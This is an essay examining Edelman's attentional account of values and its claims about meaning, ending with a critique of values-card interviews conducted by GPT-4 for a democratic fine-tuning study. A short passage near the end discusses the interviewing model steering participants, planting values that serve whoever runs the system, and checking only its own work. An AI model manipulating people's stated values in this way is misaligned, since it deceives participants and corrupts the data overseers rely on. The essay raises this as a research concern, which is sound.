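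In *Equality and Tradition*, Scheffler thinks valuing something for its own sake takes much more than this. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) explains Scheffler's four conditions using opera. People who value going to the opera believe it is worthwhile, are prone to emotions about it, such as disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance, and experience these emotions as appropriate. They also treat facts about opera as reasons when they decide what to do.

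Elizabeth Anderson, by contrast, stresses that there are many ways of valuing, including love, respect, admiration and awe. Each has its own standards for what a person should notice, feel and do. In the example that Adrian Piper discusses in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, parents who love their children are proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger.

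These accounts differ on whether a man values opera if he is convinced that a full life includes it and wishes he longed for it, but goes every spring and is bored each time. Watson's early account implies that he does, because his conviction is sincere and sometimes gets him to go. Lewis's formula also implies that he does, but only because he wishes he longed for opera. If he gave up that wish and kept going out of conviction, the formula would imply that he no longer valued it. Scheffler would say he doesn't value opera, since he lacks the emotions. Anderson could say that he respects opera, and that he would object if the city closed the opera house, but that he doesn't love it.

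On the attentional account, if he regularly listens for how the singers shape a phrase, and thinks a good life includes such listening, he has a value even though he feels nothing. This is closest to Watson's view. But Kubala reports that Watson wrote in 1987 that he had confused valuing something with judging it good, and such a judgment need not move a person at all. Edelman partly avoids this problem by requiring that people attend to what they value.

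Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it valuable. A fan of a trashy television show may look forward to it, think sadness would be appropriate if it were cancelled, and still find nothing good to say about it. Edelman would probably have to deny that this is one of the fan's values, since she doesn't think following the show is part of living well.

### Five tests

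Edelman's tests apply to an attentional policy that a person already has, and his main examples are watching the road while driving and being honest with friends. He first asks why the policy is wise. The driver gives one reason, that she doesn't want to crash, which points to a single result. The honest friend gives several unconnected reasons and suspects there are many more he hasn't discovered.

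Edelman then asks how the person would feel if those reasons no longer applied, either because the benefits were out of reach or because they would come anyway. The driver could look at the view instead if she learned that she was going to crash whatever she did, or if someone else took the wheel. But Edelman expects the friend to go on being honest even if he could magically have the same closeness and help without opening up.

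Asking whether the friend would stay honest if the benefits vanished is a poor test, because the benefits were his evidence that honesty was part of friendship. Without them, he might reasonably decide that he had been wrong about friendship, so giving up honesty would not show that he had valued it only instrumentally. A better test is to ask what he would do if he could get the benefits without being honest. Kubala relies on the same idea when he says that people would give up what they value only instrumentally "without a sense of loss" if they could get its benefits by other means.

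Edelman also asks whether the person would be glad to have a clone take over the task, or to have the result arranged automatically. The driver would, but the friend would refuse because his clone would be the one having the friendship. Some purely instrumental tasks can't be delegated, though. A man who hates jogging and does it only for his heart gains nothing from his clone's run, although he would happily take a pill that had the same effect.

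Refusing a substitute for something is generally an unreliable sign that a person cares about the thing itself. Tenen shows this with the example of Candace, who has lost a ring that belonged to her partner's grandmother. Candace wants the ring back only for her partner's sake, but no other ring will do.

The fourth test is where people's attention goes while they follow the policy. Edelman thinks that someone with an instrumental policy watches the result, ready to reconsider the policy if it isn't working, while someone with a constitutive policy gives the policy their full attention. This fits an employee who chooses his words carefully and watches his boss's face as he speaks. It fits the main examples less well, because a driver on a wet motorway at night gives the road her full attention, and a friend making a painful admission watches anxiously to see how it is received.

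The last test, from Edelman's supermarket example, is whether a person's life would be lesser if they never attended to the thing again. The driver would lose nothing she cares about if she never had to watch the road again, but the friend would lose a great deal if he were never honest with his friends.

*Values-Based Data Science & Design* includes a story about how such honesty might begin. The narrator is deeply troubled by keeping something from a friend, so on Monday he meets the friend to talk about it openly. He is surprised by how much good this does. By Tuesday he has decided, for no single reason, to be honest in all his relationships, and he finds it hard to imagine a good life without honesty.

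On Monday he had one aim, and he was presumably checking whether he felt better. If his guilt had lifted overnight, he might have stayed at home or been glad to send a clone. He didn't yet think that a life without such conversations would be a lesser one. By Tuesday all of this had changed. But Monday's honesty was hardly a policy, since he chose it for a single occasion and for its effect on him. A better contrast would be a shopkeeper who is honest with customers every day because it keeps them coming back.

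In his 2021 draft, Edelman writes that the first four conditions "almost always coincide" (the fifth is not in the draft). He gives no data and marked the appendix meant for an interview transcript "to be done", so the claim rests on his own experience. Researchers could check it by having different interviewers each ask about only one condition. If one interviewer asked about them all in a row, the answers might agree too well, because someone who has just refused to let a clone be honest for him will want his next answer to be consistent with that.

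### Diffuse benefits and final goods

Edelman uses this story to explain why he doubts that instrumental and intrinsic values can be systematically separated, and why he distinguishes focused from diffuse benefits instead. He calls focused reasoning pointy because it leads to one imagined result, and diffuse reasoning round because it rests on a tree of reasons that keeps growing.

The word "intrinsic" may have caused part of the trouble. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argues that philosophers often confuse how people value a thing with where it gets its goodness. People value final goods as ends and instrumental goods as means. Intrinsic goods have their goodness in themselves, while extrinsic goods get it from something else. Anyone who treats "final" and "intrinsic" as the same has to say that whatever is good because people enjoy it is a mere means to pleasure. Korsgaard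 rejects this and defends Kant's view that people's rational choices can make something good as an end.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) argue in *A distinction in value* that a thing can also have final value, or value for its own sake, because of its relations to other things. Candace's partner, unlike Candace, may cherish the ring for its own sake, but only because it belonged to a grandmother. Even usefulness can be a reason to value something for its own sake. Tenen gives the example of a cyclist who wants to win races but also admires the sleek design that makes her bike fast.

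Edelman was therefore right to be dissatisfied with the old distinction, because "instrumental" and "intrinsic" are not opposites. But he could have kept a clear distinction by contrasting instrumental value with final value. On Tuesday, honesty may be good because of what it does for his friendships, and he may still value it as an end. How diffuse the benefits are doesn't settle whether he values it as an end, because going to bed early has diffuse benefits too.

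However, Tenen's own distinction creates a difficulty for constitutive policies. He holds that valuing something as part of a whole is a way of valuing it for the sake of something else. A baker, for example, values a cup of sugar for the sake of the cake, even though the sugar becomes part of the cake. By this standard, someone who is honest because honesty is part of a good friendship values it for the sake of the friendship, and someone who attends to taste because it is part of living well values it for the sake of living well.

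So a judgement about parts and wholes does not by itself show that a person values something for its own sake. Tenen would look at the person's reasons and say that if the friend sometimes speaks up for reasons other than wanting his honesty to contribute to something, he values it for its own sake too. Edelman can accept this, because a person can believe that honesty is part of living well without being honest for that reason. Honesty also differs from sugar because the baker knew what cake she wanted before she measured the sugar, while the friend found out what kind of friendship he wanted partly by being honest.

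### Love, promises, work and cigarettes

The tests distinguish instrumental policies from values, but they don't capture love for a particular person. A father watching his small daughter beside a pond has one reason for watching her, keeps checking that she is safe, and would be delighted if someone put up a fence. The tests rightly treat this as an instrumental policy. He also looks out for whatever makes her laugh, which he wouldn't leave to a clone of himself and without which his life would be poorer. The tests rightly treat this as a value. But if an equally funny child took his daughter's place, he could follow both policies exactly as before, even though he would have lost the person he loves.

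Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's view can explain this, because it allows a person to have final value through a relation, such as being this man's child. They also deny that such value comes from the value of states of affairs involving the person. Anderson similarly holds, in a passage Tenen quotes, that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people and things involved. Edelman can answer that he is defining values, not love, and that the father has values about how to love his daughter. That is fair, but it means that what the father values most is not a value in Edelman's sense.

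Promises are harder to classify. A woman promised a dying neighbour that she would visit his brother every Sunday. The brother no longer recognises her and gets nothing from the visits, but she still goes, and says it is because she promised. Her reason is specific, not diffuse, but it isn't about achieving a result. She would have been relieved if the neighbour had released her from the promise, as though the visits were a chore, yet she would not send a clone in her place.

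Edelman's best reply is that she values keeping faith with people who have relied on her, and that her life would seem lesser if she stopped caring about this. That seems right, but she may still have only one reason for it. So having few reasons is a sign of an instrumental policy only if those reasons point to a result.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose a lexicographer has spent thirty years on a dictionary of a language with few remaining speakers, and whenever she talks to them, she listens for words she hasn't recorded. Her listening has a definite purpose, and she counts her entries every week, which suggests an instrumental policy. But she would let a clone take over the listening only if she were dying, and she thinks her life would be poorer without it. If a stranger published a complete dictionary, she would be heartbroken, though glad for the language. Edelman could say that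 she has both a value, listening for the words, and a goal, finishing the dictionary. The 2024 definition allows for such mixed motives, but if they are common, the conditions will coincide less often than he claims.

Addiction is the most serious problem for the clone test. A smoker won't let a clone smoke for him. He can give diffuse reasons for smoking: it calms him, gets him out of the office and marks the end of a meal. A nicotine patch doesn't satisfy him, and he gives his after-dinner cigarette his full attention. But Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that an addict's desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own", so his refusal to let a clone smoke for him may reflect only the craving.

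Wonderly points out in *Attachment, Addiction, and Vices of Valuing* that addiction closely resembles some attachments to people. Both can involve intense longing, recurring thoughts that captivate a person's attention, bliss on getting the object, and dejection after too long without it. So neither absorbed attention nor the refusal of a substitute can distinguish the smoker from the father.

A smoker who wishes he had never started can tell whether he values smoking or only desires it by asking whether his life would be lesser without cigarettes. Watson warns that a desire can colour a person's judgement, making its object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. The smoker should therefore answer when he isn't craving a cigarette, preferably after a month without one. If he still says that his life would be poorer, he may value smoking, as other people value wine. The tests don't rule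 out a value for being unhealthy or, as with cruelty, wrong.

Good habits raise the opposite problem. Edelman's textbook chapter describes Carla, who is so used to being vulnerable with her friends that she never thinks about it. She would presumably refuse to hand over being vulnerable to a clone, and she says it has diffuse benefits. But she can do it without attending to anything, so on this account it isn't one of her values. Edelman answers that other people still have to pay attention to be vulnerable, so researchers who collect values from a whole population will find it.

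The most reliable of the five tests are whether the person would give up the policy if they could get its benefits without it, and whether life would be lesser without it. But the second test nearly restates the definition, so it can't provide much independent evidence that the definition is right.

### Are goals really values?

Edelman also claims more broadly that pursuing goals can in general be reinterpreted as expressing values. Someone who starts a company may be trying to live boldly, and someone who is always working towards a target may value aiming high. He suggests that a careful observer could look for signs of this, such as the person caring more about having goals than about any one of them, or giving up pursuing goals after finding a better way to live.

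This is clearly right for some people. A runner who enters her next marathon before her blisters have healed doesn't care much about any particular finish line. But other people show none of these signs. A man campaigns for a pedestrian crossing on a road where a car killed a neighbour's child. If the council built the crossing tomorrow without his help, he would be delighted and would never go to another meeting. No other goal would do, and he doesn't think campaigning is part of living well.

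Edelman could reply that the man is expressing a value, concern for his neighbours' safety. But if any goal that someone has a reason to pursue counts as the expression of a value, nothing could count against the claim. One could also just as easily reread every value as the goal of living by that value.

Edelman's discussion of Andrew, who denounced lies to save democracy, is more useful because its interpretation of him can be tested. Edelman suspects that Andrew found meaning in tackling the biggest problem he could see, not in spreading honesty as such. He would ask Andrew whether the crusade felt less meaningful when it didn't seem to address a big problem, and whether tackling a big problem in another way, such as doing research in a library, felt just as meaningful. If Andrew answered no to both, that would be evidence against Edelman's interpretation.

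The campaigner would probably say no. He might find his meetings meaningful only when they brought the crossing closer, and see no point in working on some larger problem. He is thinking about the road rather than himself, and Watson's criticism of Frankfurt suggests that people like him are common. Watson argues that people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by asking about themselves.

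## Why should attending to a value make life meaningful?

Edelman's everyday name for a constitutive attentional policy is a "source of meaning", and he means it literally. He thinks that to experience meaning is to sense that one is in touch with what one has judged to be part of a good life. On his account, what a person is doing feels meaningful when she attends to things because of such a judgement, and meaningless when she attends only to instrumental concerns. The man campaigning for a pedestrian crossing is a problem for this account, as well as for Edelman's account of goals, if he finds his meetings meaningful only when they bring the crossing closer.

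By this standard, even choosing breakfast can be meaningful. Edelman's trip to the supermarket is meaningful if he mostly considers taste and how the food will feel in his body, but not in a month when money is so tight that he can think only about cost.

Edelman's claim is about how life feels. Kauppinen (2021), in *The Experience of Meaning*, distinguishes feeling that one's life is meaningful from its actually being so. A historian might spend thirty years studying letters that turn out to be forgeries. The work felt meaningful to her at the time, but people could disagree about whether it was. Some philosophers, such as Susan Wolf, think a meaningful life also requires engagement with something of objective worth. Edelman's claim could be true whether or not they are right.

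### Andrew, Brenda and Carla

In *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, Edelman tries out an early version of the claim on three imaginary people. One of them, Andrew, finds his crusade against lies meaningful from the start, when he still sees honesty only as a way to save democracy. So a social vision seems able to make life feel meaningful without a value. Edelman answers that the meaning came from a value Andrew already had, which was tackling the biggest problem he could see.

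Edelman's questions about when Andrew's work felt meaningful can't show whether the meaning came from what he was attending to, because Andrew could give the answers Edelman hopes for even if it came from believing that his efforts made a difference. A more informative test would compare him with a fellow campaigner who is just as absorbed in the problem but has concluded that her efforts make no difference. If she finds the work as meaningful as he does, that supports Edelman.

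In working notes for the chapter (Values-Based Data Science & Design, *Improvements for Two Things Oft*), Edelman suspects that "a kind of publicity campaign" tells people they should find it meaningful to fulfil or spread a social vision. Even if he is right, people who believe the campaign may still find this meaningful, and that feeling is what he set out to explain. There is some evidence that they do. King and Hicks (2021) report in *The Science of Meaning in Life*, a review of the psychological research, that people with a right-wing authoritarian worldview tend to find life more meaningful, mainly because they feel more strongly that their lives matter. Differences in personality, religiosity and other kinds of well-being don't account for this. Authoritarians might also have more values in Edelman's sense, but he would need to show that they do.

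Brenda is drinking her morning tea and watching a bird on the feeder when she starts to see it as her partner in a great project, because both of them are exploring what being alive is like. The moment feels deeply meaningful to her, and she thinks it belongs to a good life, but she doesn't have a policy because she has no idea how to make it happen again.

Edelman replies that people like Brenda eventually learn to live by what began as a fleeting experience. In his notes, he suggests she could do this by looking for what the moment had in common with others, such as one when a yoga teacher directed her attention to her spine. She might then adopt a policy of watching for moments when something animal, majestic and almost incomprehensible is happening around or inside her.

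This is good advice, but a policy that Brenda adopts next month can't explain why the bird moved her this morning. Edelman allows that people also experience meaning while adopting a new policy, which would explain Brenda's experience if she is starting to adopt one. It wouldn't explain the experience of someone who has a single such moment at nineteen and never has another. Edelman could more simply drop the policy requirement here and say that attention feels meaningful when people see it as part of living well. Brenda's case would then support his view that attention matters, though her attention would no longer have to be a value.

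Carla, who is vulnerable with her friends without thinking about it, is the reverse case. Edelman doubts that she experiences this as meaningful, but expects it could become meaningful if she changed friends and had to attend to it again. His other reply, that researchers would still find vulnerability among other people's values, doesn't help explain what Carla feels when she confides in a friend.

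Some evidence suggests that Carla may feel more meaning than Edelman expects. In *Routines and Meaning in Life*, Mohideen and Heintzelman asked 93 people in one study and 97 in another what they were doing at various moments, and collected more than 3,000 reports. The more routine an activity was for someone, the more meaningful life felt to them while they were doing it, even when the researchers allowed for whether the activity involved relationships, goals or helping others. However, people can pay close attention to a routine. A man may walk the same way to work every day because he likes to see how the light falls on the canal. To test Edelman's claim about Carla, researchers would have to record how much attention people were paying, as well as how routine the activity was.

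### Janet's job

Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com to feed her children, is a test case for the claim that instrumental concerns make life feel meaningless. To decide whether her choice was meaningful, Edelman would have an interviewer check that taking responsibility for her family is one of Janet's values, by asking when it is important and how she came to think so. The interviewer would then ask which policy brought each of her options to mind. Options such as moving in with her sister or sharing childcare with a neighbour would suggest she was looking for ways to take responsibility. If she considered only jobs, and would have accepted any that paid enough, her choice would not count as meaningful.

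But feeding her children is part of taking responsibility for them. If they had nothing to eat that month, Janet was being responsible by looking for any job that would feed them, and Edelman's own idea of parts and wholes explains why. He treats the two searches as rivals, but in an emergency one may be what the other consists of.

His verdict also conflicts with what many people would say about their own lives. A woman who cleaned offices at night for ten years so that her children could eat may consider it the most meaningful thing she ever did. Kauppinen notes that grunt work can give people a sense of significance if they think it is worth doing. King and Hicks mention that parenthood and caring for a dying relative can make a person's purpose clearer. Hardship itself doesn't seem to help, since they also report that people of higher socioeconomic status tend to find life more meaningful.

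Edelman could reply that he is classifying only Janet's choice of a job, and that her life as a mother may be full of values once she gets home. This defends his definition of a meaningful choice but helps less with the experience of meaning, because he also has to explain how the job feels while she does it. If she spends a shift thinking only about the rent, he has to predict that the shift will feel meaningless.

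Kauppinen, drawing on the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, distinguishes two kinds of experience. People can find an activity purposeful because of what it is for, and still wish they could skip it. They can also find an activity, such as watching a film, worth including in life for its own sake even if it serves no further purpose, which Kauppinen calls "resonance". Janet's shifts may have a purpose but no resonance, which would explain how she could be bored all night and still think the night meant something. Edelman's claim fits resonance very well, but he mistakenly treats resonance as all there is to experiencing meaning. He can still say that Janet would rather choose from a better set of options, since people can find a sacrifice meaningful and wish that nobody had to make it.

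### Coherence, purpose and significance

Psychologists usually divide the experience of meaning into more than one part. Frank Martela and Michael Steger distinguish coherence, the sense that one's life is comprehensible; purpose, a sense of direction and core goals; and significance, the sense that life has inherent value and is worth living. Many researchers replace significance with "mattering", the belief that one's life makes a difference in the world. But a hermit who loves his mornings may think his life is worth living without believing that it makes a difference to anybody. Martela et al. (2023) studied significance and mattering in 336 people and found that they overlap only partly.

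Edelman's account is closest to what Martela and Steger call significance, and it has more trouble with coherence. King and Hicks describe an experiment in which people reported more meaning in life after seeing photographs of trees in the order of the seasons than after seeing them out of order. In another, changing the font size of a questionnaire raised the scores. Presumably none of the participants considered well-ordered photographs or a readable font part of a good life. These effects make it hard to believe that the feeling of meaning is exactly a sense of being in touch with one's values, though Edelman could say that they are small disturbances in how people answer questions.

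Purpose and mattering are more serious competitors. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) first surveyed 314 social media users. With mood held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on purpose rated their lives about 0.38 standard deviations more meaningful, and the figure for mattering was 0.31. Coherence had no clear effect of its own. They then followed two other groups for a month to see which of the three predicted how meaningful life would seem later, and only mattering consistently did. After accounting for how meaningful people had found life at the start, mattering had a modest effect of 0.22 among 168 students and 0.21 in a group of 442 people, 326 of whom answered both times. The effects of purpose were 0.12 and 0.08, and neither was statistically significant.

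So people who have a purpose tend to find life meaningful, but these results leave it unclear whether purpose causes the feeling. The evidence that mattering causes it is stronger, because King and Hicks also cite experiments in which being forgotten lowered people's sense of meaning. Edelman could argue that people come to feel they matter by attending to their values, as a teacher might by watching for the moment when a pupil understands. But attention would then make her lessons feel meaningful by supporting her belief that she makes a difference. If she lost that belief but watched her pupils just as closely, her lessons should feel less meaningful.

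Edwards et al. (2025), in *Hope as a Meaningful Emotion*, found that feeling hopeful adds to the sense that life is meaningful, beyond what other positive feelings add. Edelman lists hope in his notes among the things he gets from attending to how the people close to him are growing and changing. So although the finding might seem to favour goals over values, hope could be one of the ways a value makes life feel meaningful.

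*The everyday experience of meaning in life* presents three studies, with 212, 295 and 299 participants, of the situations in which life feels meaningful or meaningless. Meaning typically came from bonding with people, helping them or having a good effect on society, all of which a person can value in Edelman's sense. Life tended to feel meaningless when people felt useless, unconnected or without direction. This fits his account less well, because someone without direction has too few goals rather than too many. Kauppinen's main example is similar. Countess Odintsova, in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*, is 29, healthy and rich, but has no wish to go on because she sees a long road ahead of her "and no goal". She has hardly any instrumental concerns, so they haven't crowded out her values. Edelman can say that her life feels empty because she lacks values, but then he should give up the idea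 that instrumental concerns are the usual cause.

### The first butterfly after winter

The best evidence that attention itself contributes to meaning comes from Kim and colleagues (2022). They proposed that "experiential appreciation" contributes to meaning in life, alongside coherence, purpose and mattering. Experiential appreciation is feeling deeply connected to what is happening and finding value in it, as people do when they stop to admire the first butterfly after a long winter. Two of the researchers, Joshua Hicks and Frank Martela, describe the work in *A New Dimension to a Meaningful Life*, published in Scientific American.

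The studies had more than 3,000 participants in all. Early in the COVID pandemic, people who coped with stress by focusing on the beauty of life also reported that life was highly meaningful. In a second study, people rated statements such as "I appreciate a wide variety of experiences", and those who agreed more strongly found life more meaningful, even when the researchers controlled for the other three dimensions. Other participants recalled the most meaningful event of their week and generally said they had felt a lot of appreciation at the time.

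The researchers also ran experiments in which some participants watched an awe-inspiring video, such as the opening of the BBC's *Planet Earth*, and others watched a more neutral one, such as a woodworking lesson. Those who saw the awe-inspiring video reported more appreciation and more meaning in life. According to *The Beyond-Human Natural World*, a review of research on nature and meaning, the nature video raised meaning by increasing appreciation. In another experiment, writing about something they were grateful for affected people similarly, compared with writing about a place they had visited that week. Hicks and Martela's article gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

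These results suit Brenda very well, and the review adds that people in earlier research named birds, trees and the sound of the sea among their main sources of meaning. But the experiments changed more than what people attended to. *Awe and meaning* reports five studies, with 1,690 participants, which found that awe can raise meaning by making people happier and lower it by making them feel small. A good mood is often enough by itself, since King and Hicks report that even reading the funny pages makes life feel more meaningful. The questions about appreciation also ask whether people find beauty and value in their experiences, not just whether they notice them, so someone who spent all afternoon watching a butterfly closely for a survey of insect numbers could still score low.

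Even if appreciation makes life meaningful, people can appreciate something without having a policy of attending to it. The participants who watched *Planet Earth* saw what the researchers had chosen for them, and may never have decided that a good life includes looking at wildlife. So the experiments support a connection between meaning and a certain kind of attention, but they don't test whether making that attention a policy adds meaning.

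### Values against goals

In a draft chapter, Edelman suggests a more direct test, which he leaves to his readers. They would ask someone what she attends to in each common situation in her life, and keep only the answers that count as values. They would then collect times when her life felt meaningful or meaningless, and list which values she had been able to live by each time. The test is whether her values explain the difference better than her goals and social visions do.

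None of the studies described here did this. Most of them asked people to rate their lives as a whole, whereas Edelman's claim is about moments, and people's later ratings can differ from how meaningful those moments felt at the time. In a five-day diary study that King and Hicks describe, people's daily mood was the best predictor of how meaningful they thought their week had been, ahead of their daily ratings of meaning. Heintzelman and Mohideen, in *Leveraging the Experience Sampling Method to Study Meaning in Everyday Life*, therefore want researchers to ask people about meaning as they go about their day.

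Kreiss and Schnell (2022), in *Have a good day!*, show that it is practical to measure how meaningful people find particular moments. They gave 62 students in Austria a handheld device that beeped at five random times a day for a week, and collected 1,863 reports of what the students were doing and how meaningful and pleasant it was. About 62% of the variation in meaning was between different moments in the same student's week, and the rest was between students, so a theory of meaningful moments has plenty to explain. Kreiss and Schnell recorded activities, such as studying or playing sport, but not what the students were attending to, and two students playing football together could have been following quite different policies about what to attend to.

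A researcher could interview people about their values and goals first, so that they couldn't adjust their answers to fit the moments they had found meaningful. At each beep, she would ask what they were attending to, whether they were making progress towards a goal, whether they felt they were making a difference, and what mood they were in. If Edelman is right, moments when people were attending to one of their values should feel more meaningful even when the other answers were the same. If he is wrong, attending to a value should make little difference to how meaningful a moment feels once she accounts for people's mood and whether they felt useful.

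Even if people clearly find an evening more meaningful when they attend to their values, Edelman could have cause and effect reversed, because attending to one's values may be easier on an evening that already feels meaningful. To rule this out, a researcher could ask some participants to attend to one of their own values while having dinner with a friend, and others to attend to a value from a stranger's list. If Edelman is right, the first group should find dinner more meaningful, even if both groups enjoy it equally.

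## How is a value turned into a values card?

To run that experiment, the researcher would first need a written record of each participant's values, such as a values card. In 2023 Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people, chosen to match the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, interview them and write the cards.

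A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One card from the study, "Igniting Curiosity", is about how ChatGPT should talk to people. Its summary is an instruction to spark real curiosity in the user, and its list includes "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest" and signs that the curiosity is genuine. Each item opens with the kind of thing to look for, in capitals, and then narrows it down. The list distinguishes one person's idea of honesty from another's. In a talk about the method, Klingefjord tells his audience to ignore the title and summary, which the model generates.

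### From a slogan to a card

Participants first chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. One is the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. The chatbot then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

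Most people answer with a goal, a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4's instructions give it four ways to follow up. It usually starts by asking what the person attends to when making similar choices. If the person replies with a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible, and what they attend to when they decide the rule is right. It can also ask for a time when they lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it can ask about somebody they admire for living by the value, and what that person would attend to.

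In an invented example, Martin, a retired bus driver, picks the homework question and answers, "My house, my rules." The chatbot asks what he looks for when he has to get a child to do something. He says he doesn't look for anything, because rules are rules. The chatbot asks what good the rules do, and he says that children who get away with everything never learn that other people are counting on them. The chatbot keeps the idea of being counted on and drops "My house, my rules."

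It then asks for a time when he taught a child this. Martin remembers that his daughter, at eleven, kept forgetting to walk the dog. He took her phone away for a week, which worked. But he is prouder of then putting her in charge of the dog altogether, so that she saw it waiting for her at the door. Ever since, he has looked for jobs that somebody would miss if a child didn't do them.

The chatbot now has two things that Martin attends to: which punishments a child will mind and which jobs somebody would miss. Its instructions tell it to check that each is constitutive, not just instrumental. It could apply one of Edelman's better tests by asking whether Martin would still look for these things if he could get the results without them. If children did their chores unprompted, he would be glad never to think about punishments again, but he would still want them to have jobs that mattered to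 someone, so the chatbot keeps only the jobs.

A second prompt turns what is left into a card, which might look like this:

> **Being Counted On**
>
> ChatGPT should help parents show children that other people depend on them.
>
> - JOBS that somebody would miss if the child left them undone
> - MOMENTS when the child sees that another person or an animal was relying on them
> - SIGNS of pride when the child has done what they promised
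> - OPENINGS for the child to say what they would like to take charge of

The first two items come from Martin's story. The third is a guess, because Martin said he was proud but didn't say his daughter was. The model added the fourth. Martin can ask for changes until he is satisfied, and he might remove the fourth item because children don't choose their jobs in his house. But if he leaves it in because it sounds reasonable, the card will list something he has never made a habit of attending to.

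The card leaves out Martin's belief that a father is entitled to obedience. Edelman would defend the omission because he would call the belief a social vision. Martin might still feel that the belief was his main point.

The check for instrumental criteria also misses some. Another real card from the homework question, "Inspiring Discipline", lists "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline", which are a means to an end.

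### When two cards record the same value

Before showing a participant the card GPT-4 has written, such as Martin's card about being counted on, the software looks for existing cards with similar lists, ignoring titles and summaries. It then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same value. If GPT-4 finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise the new card joins the collection.

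In their 2023 proposal, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord counted two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situations. The 2024 paper uses a stricter test that fits the attentional account better. Two cards match only if people following them would attend to exactly the same things. Suppose a mother looks for tasks that her son can finish without help. She and Martin might both put a boy in charge of cooking dinner on Thursdays, but she would attend to whether he can manage the recipe, and Martin to whether anyone will go hungry if he fails. If they agreed about every such choice, their values would count as identical under the 2023 rule but different under the 2024 rule.

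The two cards must meet three further criteria. Someone who produced one card must feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must be about equally detailed. If their lists differ at all, the people who produced the cards must regard the difference as an oversight and agree that both cards should be corrected in the same way.

This last criterion makes "exactly" much less strict. If another participant's card matched Martin's but also included the item about letting children choose, GPT-4 would have to predict whether Martin would say he had forgotten this item or disagreed with it, because the two never meet to compare lists. The study ended with 85 cards for its 500 participants, so how GPT-4 makes these predictions matters a lot.

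The merged cards then become the points of the moral graph. GPT-4 writes short stories about people changing from one value to another, and each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser. The researchers draw a link between two values where most participants agree. For example, participants thought that someone who moved from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" had become wiser about motivation. The finished graph had 100 links, and the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, to identify the wisest values for each context.

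### What approval can show

In 2023, 97% of participants reached a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". When the researchers later asked participants about the merged cards, 95% felt that theirs represented them well. The whole process, including the stories, took a median of 15 minutes. These results are a good answer to Edelman's worry about how much introspection his account demands, because they show that people without training can finish the interview quickly and usually recognize the result as their own.

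These figures don't show that the cards are accurate. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial, says in a note that there isn't always a value beneath a rule. When there isn't, the chatbot "tends to find something else" that matters to the person. So 97% is the share of people for whom the chatbot found something to write down, and some of their first answers may not have been based on a value.

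The 95% figure has no baseline. People often recognise themselves in horoscopes, and many participants might also have recognised themselves in a stranger's card. Researchers could test this by showing each participant their own card and one somebody else produced for the same question, then asking which is theirs. If participants usually picked correctly, their approval would be much stronger evidence that the cards capture their individual values.

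Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, give a reason to want such a test. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month and then spent two hours judging an AI's account of their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire with only moderate accuracy, and it tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. The questionnaire has weaknesses, so the AI may sometimes have been right where it differed. Still, people can evidently find an AI's understanding convincing even when it disagrees with their questionnaire answers.

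Participants' approval of a card also doesn't show that they would approve of an AI that acts on it. None of them had used a model trained on the moral graph, and the institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once such a model did things that some of them disliked.

### The model as author

GPT-4 might add an item to Martin's card, and more generally, the model might write a value itself and then ask the person to approve it. Edelman and Klingefjord raised this problem themselves in 2023, warning that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and could even plant false values that serve whoever runs the system.

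The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on one that just sounds good. This is weak protection, because the model is checking its own work. The person's edits are a better safeguard, but only if the chatbot acts on them. In the one transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print, the chatbot submits a woman's card about religion unchanged, although she has accepted it only for use with fellow Christians.

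Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values in this format are harder to make up, because people learn what to attend to only by living by the value. This is a good reason to trust an item that a participant supplies, as Martin supplied the jobs somebody would miss. But recognising a plausible item on a finished card takes much less experience than thinking of one.

In their 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about free text. When a person's stated wishes come out of a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what they would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted, and they may be satisfied even if they were subtly manipulated. The interview for a values card is also such a conversation. The card's format can exclude a slogan, but a value the model suggested can still pass if it has the right form. They present the 2023 study as a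 case study, but leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI as people would want. No independent team seems to have repeated the study.

The interview might also change people's values while recording them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus. Taylor would expect some change, because he thinks putting a value into words partly shapes it. In the 2023 trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. Some probably did see more clearly what they already cared about, but someone the chatbot had talked into a new value could say the same. A useful check would be to interview people again a few weeks later, with a different interviewer, and see whether the same items came up.

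*Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, a bachelor's thesis by van der Veek (2026), gives some indirect evidence of how faithfully models record values. It tested three models small enough to run on a home computer, using 20 conversations in which people reflected on public safety. The models agreed strongly with human coders about which values had come up. Their summaries of what a value meant were usually roughly similar to those of the coders and of the other models, but nearly equivalent in only 38 to 46% of cases. Larger models may do better, but this part of the task matters most for a values card, because a record that someone mentioned responsibility is of little use without what they meant by it.

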